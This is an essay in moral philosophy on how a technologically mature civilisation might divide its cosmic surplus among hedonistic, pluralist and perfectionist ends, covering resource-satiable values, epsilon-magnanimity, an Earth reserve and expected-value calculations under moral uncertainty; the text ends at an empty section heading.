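# Splitting post-human resources among rival moral ends: diminishing returns and moral uncertainty

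## What is left to divide, and which ends compete for it?

The division of post-human resources is a problem in moral philosophy that arises for a civilisation with nearly every technology physics permits. It has given its human members generous and secure lives, and still has almost all the matter and energy it can reach left over. The civilisation could spend this whole surplus on the moral end it thinks most likely to be right, or split it among several ends so that a mistake about morality would not waste all of it. The main candidates are pleasure; a mixture of basic goods such as happiness, knowledge and friendship; and the development of excellence.

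The likely recipients are digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Philosophers dispute whether such beings are possible, but most people debating the surplus assume that they are.

### How large the surplus is

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies that astronomers can see are already out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that now lie within about 16.5 billion light years, a region he named the affectable universe. He estimates that it holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the galaxy counts are rough, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. An older estimate by Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*,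 is about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so the star count is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

The usable amount could be much smaller. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter, and about 98% of all matter is dark matter or gas so thin that it may never be useful. These errors mostly cancel out when the question is what fraction of resources each end should get. They still matter to anyone who thinks value levels off at some point, because the absolute amount determines how close a civilisation could get to that point.

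### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, asked how humans could share a world with beings that make much better use of resources than humans do. They call such a being a super-beneficiary, which they define as one that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Then they compare three policies:

- (A) 100% of resources go to humans.
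- (B) 100% go to super-beneficiaries.
- (C) 99.99% go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, prefers (B). But (C) gives the super-beneficiaries only one ten-thousandth less, so if their well-being rises in proportion to resources, (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B). From an ordinary human standpoint, (A) is best, but (C) still gives humans 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies. That is two million galaxies, or more than a hundred million stars for each person now alive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that (C) may be 90% or more as desirable as (A) for humans. Human interests therefore look resource-satiable, meaning that a small fraction of the available resources would satisfy them almost fully.

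*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary for Arb Research, complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain where the 90% comes from, and that they presumably rely on diminishing returns. It adds that Bostrom, in an earlier paper, thought future humans might find new, resource-intensive ways to be very well off, in which case returns would diminish more slowly.

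A rough calculation gives the figure some support. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the power available to humanity does humans the same amount of good, with today's level as the zero point. By Ord's figures, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, and a civilisation that captured the light of every star in the affectable universe would have about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, roughly 33.5 tenfold increases. Cutting the human share to 0.01% removes four of these, leaving humans with about 88% of the benefit. The percentage would be higher if human benefit levels off faster than this, and far lower for someone who wants galaxies for their own sake.

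So (C) is a decent settlement between humans and everybody else, but it doesn't fully specify what to do with the 99.99%. That share goes to whichever beings are best at turning resources into well-being, and philosophers disagree about what well-being is. Two people could both accept (C) and want to fill the galaxies with completely different things.

### Three ends that agree today

The hedonistic end is as much pleasant experience and as little suffering as possible. The pluralist end is a combination of basic goods, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship, autonomy and beauty. A pluralist thinks that a life or a world with only one of these goods is missing something, however much of it there is. The perfectionist end is the development of excellence, such as deep knowledge, great art and difficult achievement.

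Philosophers use the word "perfectionism" in several ways. Historically it refers to theories on which the human good is the development of human nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) lists Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green as perfectionists in this sense. A theory about human nature gives little guidance on what sort of non-human mind to build. The kind of perfectionism that competes for the surplus is broader and starts from a list of objectively excellent things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, it includes versions that do not centre on humans at all.

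Pluralists and perfectionists both value knowledge and achievement, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give balance among goods and the height of achievement. Some perfectionists would accept a world in which only a few individuals reach extraordinary heights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* describes Nietzsche as caring about the flourishing of certain "higher types" and denying that suffering is inherently bad. But perfectionism does not require concentrating on a few. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, notes that some perfectionists have been anti-egalitarian while others have favoured material equality, and that much depends on which states they count as good.

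At present these disagreements have little effect on what anyone should do. A child cured of malaria suffers less, goes to school, keeps her friends, and might one day do something difficult and admirable. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about theories of well-being generally. Money, health and education are useful for nearly everything, and the objective goods that people seek usually make their experience better too. They regard this agreement as a contingent fact about our world. Philosophers tested their theories against the same familiar cases, so the theories agree on those cases but can diverge widely on unfamiliar ones.

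### What changes when someone can design the minds

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could turn resources into well-being more efficiently than humans do. Three of them matter on almost any view. Software copies itself quickly and exactly. A digital mind needs no farmland, housing or medicine, so its cost of living could be very low: if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would buy 120 times as much life. And computer hardware switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. (Copying sits oddly on the list. As the Arb Research commentator points out, large numbers give digital minds a large collective claim on resources, but they don't make any individual digital mind better at using them.)

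Two more ways concern pleasure. Human enjoyment fades through boredom and tolerance, and a designer could leave those mechanisms out. More speculatively, a designer could make pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue for this on evolutionary grounds. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future reproduction within moments, while no single meal or mating affects reproduction nearly as much per second. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and a designer would not have to copy that imbalance.

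If well-being is getting what you want, as some people think, a designer could also build minds with very strong preferences, or with ones that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Satisfying a wish of that kind has no value in itself under any of the three ends.

The eighth way covers the goods on the pluralist's and the perfectionist's lists. A digital mind could know more than any human and keep up more and deeper friendships for far longer. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine "super-achievers", which would pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring or getting distracted. They take this from Hurka and Tasioulas's account of achievement, on which the best achievements meet hard goals through plans with many layers of sub-plans.

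The last way is to change the size of the mind. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, the best use of a given amount of resources is an enormous number of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the best use is a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if something special happened at the human scale, a coincidence that Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious.

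Each end would fill its galaxies with different kinds of minds. The hedonist's might contain what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. The pluralist's would contain people of some sort, who strive, learn, fall in love and make things. The perfectionist's might contain a handful of vast minds working on problems nobody else could understand. Small design decisions can turn one of these worlds into another. A hedonist would see no drawback in a mind that never tires of a pleasure, but the Arb Research commentator doubts that such a mind would ever move on to anything else. A pluralist who thinks that good lives balance several goods would consider that a defect.

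Competition for resources would be less of a problem if each party thought the others' worlds were about half as good as its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much bigger gaps. They argue that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, with the best uses many times better than nearly all the others. They cite, among other evidence, a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such self-reports are weak evidence about what galaxies could support. The argument from the number of possible uses seems stronger, because with so many ways to arrange matter, it would be odd if a use picked for its beauty also came close to maximizing pleasure.

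### Credence and value

A person's credence in a moral view is the probability she gives to its being correct. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, use the example of someone with 60% credence in consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter), 30% in Kantianism and 10% in virtue ethics. If her 60% is spread evenly over three versions of consequentialism, at 20% each, the single theory she thinks most likely is Kantianism. The same could happen to someone who leans towards pluralism but is unsure which list of goods is right. Which end is most likely to be right therefore depends on how finely she divides the views.

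A value function gives the value that each amount of resources can yield on one moral view. It might assign 0 to no galaxies, 6 to one galaxy and 10 to two. Such numbers need a scale, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define using gambles. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future then has value 0.8 if getting it for certain is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction.

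Value functions come in different shapes:

- Value is linear if twice the resources yield twice the value at any scale. Ten billion galaxies are then worth half as much as twenty billion, and a perfect Milky Way on its own is worth one part in 20 billion of the maximum.
- Value is concave if each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. If value goes with the square root of resources, the first quarter of the galaxies yields half of the total value, and the second quarter adds only about 21% more.
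- Value is bounded if it can never exceed some ceiling. Say the ceiling is 1 and each new galaxy closes half of the remaining gap. One galaxy yields 0.5, two yield 0.75, and ten yield more than 0.999.

If value is bounded and keeps rising, it must eventually flatten out, but concave value can be unbounded. The square root, for example, grows without limit, though more and more slowly.

### Doubt and disagreement

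The surplus could end up split because one decision-maker controls it and does not know which moral view is correct, or because many people each control some of it and disagree. Barrett and Schmidt note that philosophers have mostly studied these situations separately. Moral uncertainty theorists ask what an individual should do given her own doubts, and public reason liberals ask which laws a government may enforce on citizens who reasonably disagree.

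*Convergence and Compromise*, a companion Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives a clear example of the second situation. Most people in a society want a pleasant, free and abundant future on a familiar scale, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible total well-being. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy. This trade gives both groups nearly all they hoped for, and it doesn't depend on anyone being uncertain.

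The weights also come from different sources. A lone decision-maker weighs the ends by her credences, which a good new argument should change. Among many holders, the weights come from ownership and bargaining power, which a good argument may not change. Owners may also want things that no moral view recommends. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might collect galaxies as others collect coins, or want ever more shrines to themselves. A bargain among owners would have to give some weight to a wish for shrines, which a conscientious person in doubt about morality would ignore. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very rich people to spend a larger share on others, since personal wants are satisfied first, but they estimate that billionaires now give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth could earn.

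Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for preferring (C) come from both situations. They cite hedging against moral error, which is a response to doubt, and game theory and realpolitik, which only make sense where there are other parties to deal with. The two situations affect each other, because disagreement about morality among intelligent people is a good reason to be less sure of one's own view. They also become hard to separate when a whole society has to choose. Barrett and Schmidt point out that it is unclear whose credences a government should act on. They suggest, among other things, addressing the argument to one person, using her own credences, and then repeating it for others whose credences differ. These people might all come to favour a split and still disagree about the proportions.

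## Why reserve a small share for values that are cheap to satisfy?

Some of what people care about would take so few resources to provide that whoever controls the surplus would barely notice the loss. Ordinary human comfort is one example, since 0.01% of the reachable galaxies might give humans most of the benefit they could get from all of them. Such values are resource-satiable. A value is insatiable if even a large fraction of the available resources would leave much of it unmet. Whether a value is satiable depends partly on the total resources available. Feeding every hungry person would have ruined a medieval kingdom, but a civilisation that controlled one star could do it easily.

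An older version of the idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who claimed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that all the basic principles of morality and politics are satiable, meaning that they can be met completely. Edward (2022) argues that this claim is inconsistent with Raz's approach to saving lives. The case for a small reserved share requires much less, because only some values need to be satiable, but those values must also take few resources to satisfy. An ambition to build a sculpture from half the reachable galaxies is satiable in Raz's sense, because the sculpture would eventually be complete, but a small share could not satisfy it.

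### Making sure that nobody gets nothing

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, considered what governments should aim for if machines that far outperform humans made the world economy vastly larger. One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would have cost about $304 trillion a year, more than twice world output in 2017, even after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. Spending 5% of world output would have given each person only about $840. If the economy grew to $6 quadrillion, the same 5% would pay for the full $40,000.

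That requires growth by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks an economy of emulated human brains could double every year or even every month. They argue that the case for a guaranteed income would then be stronger than today, because the payments would be more generous, the government would redistribute a smaller share of output, and it would matter less if people stopped working.

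They make the same point about foreign aid. If a state is so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing matters enormously, and giving 10% instead of 0.1% matters much less. Suppose the state could either guarantee 0.1% or take an even chance of giving 10% or nothing. The gamble gives fifty times as much aid in expectation. It would be the better choice in a poor world, where each extra dollar of aid does about as much good as the last. But when 0.1% is enough for everyone, the gamble mainly adds a 50% chance that nobody gets help.

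They therefore conclude that when resources are very abundant, the priority is to minimise the probability that generosity ends up at zero. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

Their third example is a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want, including cheap meat, and only slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while the economy is small but discourages it once the economy is large enough, as would any planner who cares about animals at all. This conclusion relies on the cost of ending factory farming falling as a share of income. Suppose each doubling of income does people the same amount of good, and ending factory farming costs a fixed $1 trillion a year. That is 1% of income in a $100 trillion economy and 0.01% in a $10 quadrillion economy. A planner who gives animals a hundredth of the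 weight that another planner does will act when the economy is about a hundred times larger. But if people eat more meat, or more expensive meat, as they get richer, the cost might stay at 1% of income forever, and growth would never change the planner's decision.

History so far looks more like the second case. As the Forethought essay on compromise points out, factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals, although the world had become far richer. This suggests that wealth alone won't protect weakly held values. It doesn't refute the example, since the tipping point could lie at a higher level of wealth, and Bostrom and colleagues expect meat substitutes to eventually remove the conflict.

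Bostrom and colleagues give three grounds for wanting the floor:

- **Existing preferences.** Many people hold satiable values that lose out today only because resources are short, and they would rank a future with a floor above one without. It also works as insurance while nobody knows who will end up in control. Most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives.
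- **Moral uncertainty.** A decision-maker who thinks a value might be correct can honour it at trivial cost. Bostrom has proposed handling such doubts with a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and such a parliament may well vote for the floor.
- **Generosity.** People may have an obligation to be charitable, or at least, as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "to not be a complete jerk".

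The three reasons for reserving a small share protect different values. Existing preferences protect only what living people already want, and in practice only if those people have some bargaining power. Moral uncertainty can protect an ideal that no living person champions, and it applies even to a single ruler with nobody to bargain with. Generosity applies even to someone who is completely certain that her own view is right, but because generosity needs a recipient, it gives her little reason to realise an ideal that nobody cares about.

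### Which values qualify

Bostrom and colleagues extend the floor only to values that are resource-satiable, have at least a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with more strongly supported values only for resources. Without the requirement about opposition, the floor would cover a sadist who wanted one small planet of people to torment. His wish would take few resources and have a supporter, but almost everyone else would object to it for reasons unrelated to the resources it would use.

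"A little support" is vague, and guaranteeing a minimum to every value that has supporters takes a small share of resources only if each claim is small. If each of eight billion people reserved one star, the total would be less than a hundred-millionth of the reachable stars, even on the lowest estimate that Bostrom and colleagues cite, 10¹⁸. If each reserved a galaxy, the total would be 40% of the reachable galaxies.

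Preserving masterpieces is probably the easiest case for a small reserved share. A perfectionist who wants the greatest works of art and science to survive, along with some minds able to appreciate them, would need only a tiny part of one solar system, and it is hard to think of anyone who would object except to the resources it would use. But a perfectionist who wants the highest achievements physically possible would always have a use for a larger mind and a longer project, so a small share might leave her far from satisfied.

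A small share of resources is also enough if what matters is that one flourishing civilisation exists. A pluralist who wants happiness, knowledge, friendship and freedom to occur together somewhere could have this around a single star. But if she thinks each additional good life adds as much value as the last, one civilisation has only a tiny fraction of the value of billions.

Preserving Earth would take few resources, and many people want it, but it may face direct opposition. Wild animals starve and eat one another, and a hedonist could object to that suffering regardless of the resources involved. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an epsilon-magnanimous future might help wild animals and reduce their hardship, but someone who values untouched nature would see that as interference. Because the two sides disagree about what should happen on the same planet, giving them more galaxies would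 not settle the dispute.

The goal of creating as much bliss as possible doesn't qualify for the reserved share because it is insatiable. Someone who values blissful experience linearly gets only 0.01% of what she wants from 0.01% of the galaxies. A hedonist may also hold satiable values, such as wanting everyone now alive to be happy, and the reserved share would cover those.

Some values take few resources to satisfy and meet all the conditions, but a reserved share still can't satisfy them. A person who wants nobody anywhere to suffer terribly gains little from one galaxy free of suffering if the others are full of it. She needs a rule that binds everyone. Shulman and Bostrom expect such a rule to be an important part of any consensus, since humans can thrive without anyone creating extremely bad lives.

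### Preserving Earth and converting the rest

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, is a detailed proposal for a reserve. It would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other Earth life, and subject the rest of the accessible cosmos to "radical optimization", which means rearranging matter to produce as much as possible of whatever is morally valuable. The *Publications* page on Baum's website lists a 2026 version in the journal *Futures* under his name alone.

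Baum and Owe imagine a genie that can do anything physics permits, will grant humanity one wish, and cannot reason morally. Evolution shaped humans for reproduction, so they are unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of matter by any moral standard. A genie told to maximise welfare might therefore replace them. Some people think replacing everyone with better beings would be an improvement, and others think it would be a catastrophe. Reserving a region for Earth's inhabitants and optimising the rest gives both sides nearly everything they want, even if the reserve is the whole Milky Way. Earth's inhabitants would lose little by staying inside it, since they have so far sent only five probes towards interstellar space. Baum and Owe leave open where the boundary should run, what to optimise the rest for, and what should happen on Earth.

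Baum and Owe also think the division might be the best outcome rather than just a compromise. If preserving a place has finite value, one can weigh that value against the gain from converting it. Preservation might be worth more than conversion on a living planet with billions of years of history, but not on a barren one. The reserve is also a safeguard against error. If a machine misunderstands its instructions and fills the galaxies with smiley faces instead of happy minds, Earth may survive, though Baum and Owe concede that such a failure could breach the reserve's boundary too.

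Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even where there is no life, which could be an argument for leaving the whole cosmos alone. Baum and Owe reply that it seems clearly good to turn a dead planet into another Earth. Their reply is persuasive about new Earths, but less so about turning planets into pleasure machines. An opposing objection is that preferring humans because they are human is mere prejudice. Baum and Owe accept that such prejudice is wrong, and admit that they cannot definitively reject converting Earth as well. They are more sceptical of letting Earth life and the new beings live side by side. If the new beings enjoyed having Earth's animals as pets, they would probably enjoy a wildlife reserve more.

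Bostrom had suggested a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the Milky Way as the reserve and the other galaxies converted into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He said this would be nearly as good, in fractional terms, as converting everything. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that reserving the Milky Way changes only what happens there, so pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant to whether it is right. The reserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium in its place could support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Haggstrom compares the fractional defence to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve but doubts that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

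I think Haggstrom is right about anyone who is certain that total pleasure is all that matters.

For a convinced hedonist, the loss is astronomical even if it is a small fraction of the whole. Someone who is unsure about hedonism faces a different choice, because the reserve might contain the only thing of value in the universe. Even the convinced hedonist may have reason to accept the reserve. The Milky Way is one of the 20 billion galaxies at stake, so conceding it is worthwhile if that raises the chance of getting the others by more than one in 20 billion. Baum and Owe worry that disagreement about the cosmos could lead to war, in a world with about 13,400 nuclear weapons, and avoiding even a tiny risk of that would justify the concession. The objection does support a smaller reserve. If humans would be almost as content with the Solar System, the other hundred billion or more stars in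 the Milky Way would add very little.

### Cheap claims that grow

The $40,000 income costs 5% of a $6 quadrillion economy only if the number of recipients stays at 7.6 billion. If the economy and the population both doubled six times, output per person would not change, and software can double its numbers six times in an afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom say that such population growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". If digital minds have the same right to the income as humans, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would be no better for humans, because digital minds are much cheaper to keep alive.

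The floor therefore has to limit the number of claimants as well as the amount each receives. Bostrom and colleagues mention that anyone who creates a new mind could be required to set aside enough money beforehand to give it a decent life. Reserves can multiply too. Baum and Owe consider preserving other inhabited planets, and leaving regions converted early as they are when someone discovers a better way to convert matter. Each exception is reasonable, but if every generation of beings gets to keep its region, there will be less and less left to improve.

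Competition for status is harder to deal with. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in relative status "structurally scarce". The Forethought essay imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If the rival wants the same, doubling both their budgets puts neither ahead. A designer could leave this desire out of digital minds, but removing it from humans might damage parts of their nature that they value.

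Contested sacred places are similar. A hill takes up almost no resources, but if two religions each demand sole control of it, abundance can't satisfy both. Even with a perfect replica in every galaxy, the believers would still want the original. The Forethought essay makes a related point about worship: two people who agree that worship matters but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Earth may be the largest contested place, since there is only one original. Baum and Owe suggest that it could stay as morally and politically divided as it is now, which would leave these disputes unresolved.

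### Keeping the reserve once others exist

Once everyone has agreed on a reserve and people have created the digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is to keep either side from trampling the other. On the view that morality is about making people happy rather than creating happy people, no one has a duty to create these minds. But once they exist, their interests count like anyone else's, and humans who keep the reserve might be withholding it from actual beings who could get far more out of it.

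They might also lose a vote on it. If each digital mind has one vote, copying could quickly make digital minds an enormous majority with control over taxes and property. Bostrom and colleagues see three options, which are to deny votes to minds that may be just like human ones, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. They suggest that one way to deny equal votes is to make voting rights inherited, so that anyone who creates a new voter splits her own voting power with it and each family's total stays constant.

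Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that have very good lives and are motivated to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. The Forethought essay suggests that superintelligent systems might also make unbreakable contracts. Because such contracts can still be unfair, Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept the same rule among humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would limit reproduction or require parents to post a bond, so similar limits on digital minds look acceptable. As for the reserve itself, they point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

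Designing minds to approve of human privileges is more troubling. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural default and a digital mind may not, so its programmers have to choose some preferences for it. They add that an engineered child might have suppressed desires that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could endorse the arrangement wholeheartedly. These replies address harm to the minds better than they address fairness. Humans would be designing the voters who decide whether humans keep their privileges, and the voters' contentment would not show that the privileges are just. A small reserve is easier to defend than a large one because it deprives fewer beings and takes less from them.

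### What the floor leaves undivided

A floor that covers human welfare, Earth, the library and one flourishing civilisation could still leave well over 99.99% of the surplus. Only people with insatiable values would then have something left to gain, such as hedonists who want as much bliss as possible, pluralists who want as many good lives as possible and perfectionists who want the greatest possible achievements. Epsilon-magnanimity gives them no guidance on how to share the rest. Bostrom and colleagues say only that more generosity than the minimum "would be nice".

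Bargaining also gets harder once people are very rich. According to the Forethought essay, some people who bargained today might get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once very rich, they would already have those goods, and their remaining wants would be linear, meaning that satisfaction grows in proportion to resources. The essay's forecast is that people with linear values would usually gain little by trading with one another. Baum and Owe sketch a cosmos divided like a pie, with each slice optimised for a different set of values. They leave the sizes of the slices, which need not be equal, to a moral or political process that nobody has yet designed.

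## When does expected value favour a split?

A decision-maker who is unsure which end is right can work out how to divide resources if she knows how likely each end is to be right and how its value grows with resources. For each possible division, she multiplies its value on each view by her credence in that view and adds up the results. The best division is the one with the highest total. Philosophers call this approach maximising expected choiceworthiness, or expected value across theories. It needs a common scale for comparing units of value on different views. Philosophers disagree about where such a scale could come from, but suppose she has one.

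MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the method in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* and give an example in which it favours a split. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, treating Anne, splitting and treating Charlotte are worth 50, 49 and 0. If it counts fully, they are worth 50, 98 and 100. The expected values are 50, 73.5 and 50, so Susan should split the vial, although neither theory ranks splitting first.

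Splitting the vial has the highest expected value because Anne gets almost nothing from the second half. Suppose instead that half a vial did each patient half as much good as a whole one. Splitting would then be worth 25 if only Anne counts and 75 if both do, an average of 50, which is no better than giving the whole vial to either patient. Susan would be just as uncertain, but her uncertainty would no longer be a reason to split.

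### When value is linear

Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in the hedonistic end, 0.3 in the pluralist end and 0.2 in the perfectionist end. She divides the surplus among them in shares x₁, x₂ and x₃, which add up to 1. Each end scores 0 if it gets nothing and 1 if it gets everything. Resources spent on one end add nothing to another's score, which makes the competition between them as strong as possible.

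If value is linear, the expected value of a division is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃. Moving one percent of the surplus from the pluralist end to the hedonistic end adds 0.005 and subtracts 0.003, however much has already been moved. The best division is therefore 100/0/0, with an expected value of 0.5. Dividing in proportion to credence, 50/30/20, would yield only 0.38.

Stakes can change which end receives the resources. If the whole surplus is worth twice as much on the pluralist view as on the others, the pluralist end scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and receives everything. The allocation changes abruptly, from no galaxies for the pluralist end at a stakes ratio of 1.66 to all of them at 1.67. Expected value permits a split only when ends tie exactly for the highest product of credence and stakes, and then every division between the tied ends is equally good.

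Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor, James, who can fund work on poverty or animal welfare and is very unsure how to weigh one against the other. They report that many people in his position feel a powerful pull towards splitting the money. Expected value favours a split only if returns diminish on at least one of the two views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that either the value in such cases isn't really linear, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause, despite the intuition.

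If value grew faster than resources, the case for going all-in would be even stronger. For example, if value grew with the square of resources, the 50/30/20 split would have an expected value of 0.16, compared with 0.5 for going all-in.

### When returns diminish

If value is concave, the first galaxies given to the hedonistic end add more value than the last ones, so at some point the next galaxy does more good elsewhere. The decision-maker should shift resources until the last unit given to each end adds the same expected value. This means p·v′(x) must be equal for every end that gets a share, where p is the credence in that end and v′(x) is the extra value from one more unit when the end already has x. If p·v′(x) were higher for one end than another, she could increase expected value by moving a little to the higher one. An end gets nothing if even its first unit would add less expected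 value than the last unit does elsewhere.

Two shapes give neat answers:

- **Logarithmic value.** If v(x) = ln x, the marginal value is 1/x. Equalising p/x makes the shares proportional to the credences, and since both add up to 1, the shares equal the credences: 50/30/20.
- **Power value.** If v(x) = xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the shares are proportional to p^(1/(1−a)). For the square root (a = 0.5) this means squaring the credences to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which gives shares of about 66/24/10.

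The logarithmic result matches Proportionality, the rule that a view held with x% credence should direct x% of the resources. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends this rule on other grounds. Among other concave functions, the square root gives the most probable end a share larger than its credence, while a function that levels off faster than the logarithm gives it a smaller one.

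If value grows with the square root of resources, the best split has an expected value of 0.62, about a quarter more than the 0.5 from giving everything to the most probable end. If the exponent is 0.9 instead, the best shares are proportional to the credences raised to the tenth power, or about 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. This split is still better than giving everything to one end, but its expected value is 0.5003, so the gain is negligible.

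A bettor on a horse race faces the same problem, since exactly one horse will win and she loses whatever she put on the others, just as resources spent on a mistaken end would be lost. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, solved the problem for utility that is a logarithmic, power or exponential function of wealth. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* (2020) restated the two best-known cases. A bettor who maximises the logarithm of her wealth bets on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning, and one who maximises wealth itself puts everything on the horse with the highest product of probability and odds.

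In an example from Ferguson and Gilstein, three horses have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of winning and return $100, $10 and $1.50 per dollar. A bettor with logarithmic utility stakes 10%, 30% and 60% of her money. If the return on the first horse rises to $1,000, she still stakes 10% on it. Likewise, if value is logarithmic and engineers find a way to make bliss with a tenth of the resources, the hedonistic share should stay at 50%. Under square-root value, efficiency does affect the split. A fourfold improvement in the pluralist's technology would move the shares from 66/24/10 to about 38/55/6. Under linear value, it would move the whole surplus to the pluralist end.

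Higher stakes affect the split differently from better technology. If the decision-maker came to think the pluralist end mattered twice as much at every level of resources, its share under logarithmic returns would rise from 30% to 46%.

Shares should equal credences only if value is logarithmic in resources. Over many races, betting in proportion to the probabilities makes a fortune grow as fast as possible, but this argument for proportional shares doesn't apply to a civilisation that divides its surplus only once.

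### How much the returns must diminish

The scale of a value function is based on gambles, so its shape determines what chance of the whole surplus, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good for an end as getting half the surplus for certain. That chance is 50% if value is linear in resources and 71% if value goes with their square root. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that a total utilitarian who thinks twice the welfare is twice as good doesn't have to give it twice the utility, the number used in the expected value calculation. She might be cautious about gambles with welfare, and that caution alone would make her value function concave.

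The table gives the results for the running example. Going all-in on the hedonistic end always yields 0.5.

| Value of a share x | A sure half is as good as this chance of everything | Best shares | Expected value of best shares | Expected value of 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 50% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nearly linear: x^0.9 | 54% | 99.4 / 0.6 / 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Square root: x^0.5 | 71% | 66 / 24 / 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
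| Logarithmic: ln(1 + 100x), rescaled | 85% | 50.5 / 29.9 / 19.6 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Quickly satisfied: 1 − e^(−10x) | 99% | 38 / 33 / 29 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The last column might reassure anyone who knows that returns diminish but not exactly how fast. A proportional split does nearly as well as the best split in the bottom three rows. It does badly only where value is close to linear, losing about a quarter or a sixth of what is achievable.

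The logarithmic row uses ln(B + x) rather than ln(x), because the pure logarithm falls without limit as the share x approaches zero. With ln(x), a future with nothing for one end would be infinitely bad on that view, and even an end held with one-in-a-billion credence would get a share. B is a head start, the amount of the good that already exists as a fraction of the whole surplus. The table sets it at 1%.

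A large head start can remove the case for a split. If each good already exists in half the quantity the surplus could provide (B = 0.5), the best shares are 75/25/0. If B = 1.5, they are 100/0/0. The value function is the same logarithm in both cases, but at the higher B the surplus covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out more generally that a concave function is approximately linear over a small enough range. Diminishing returns therefore favour a split only if an end's value curves noticeably between getting none of the surplus and getting all of it.

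### A satiable end beside an insatiable one

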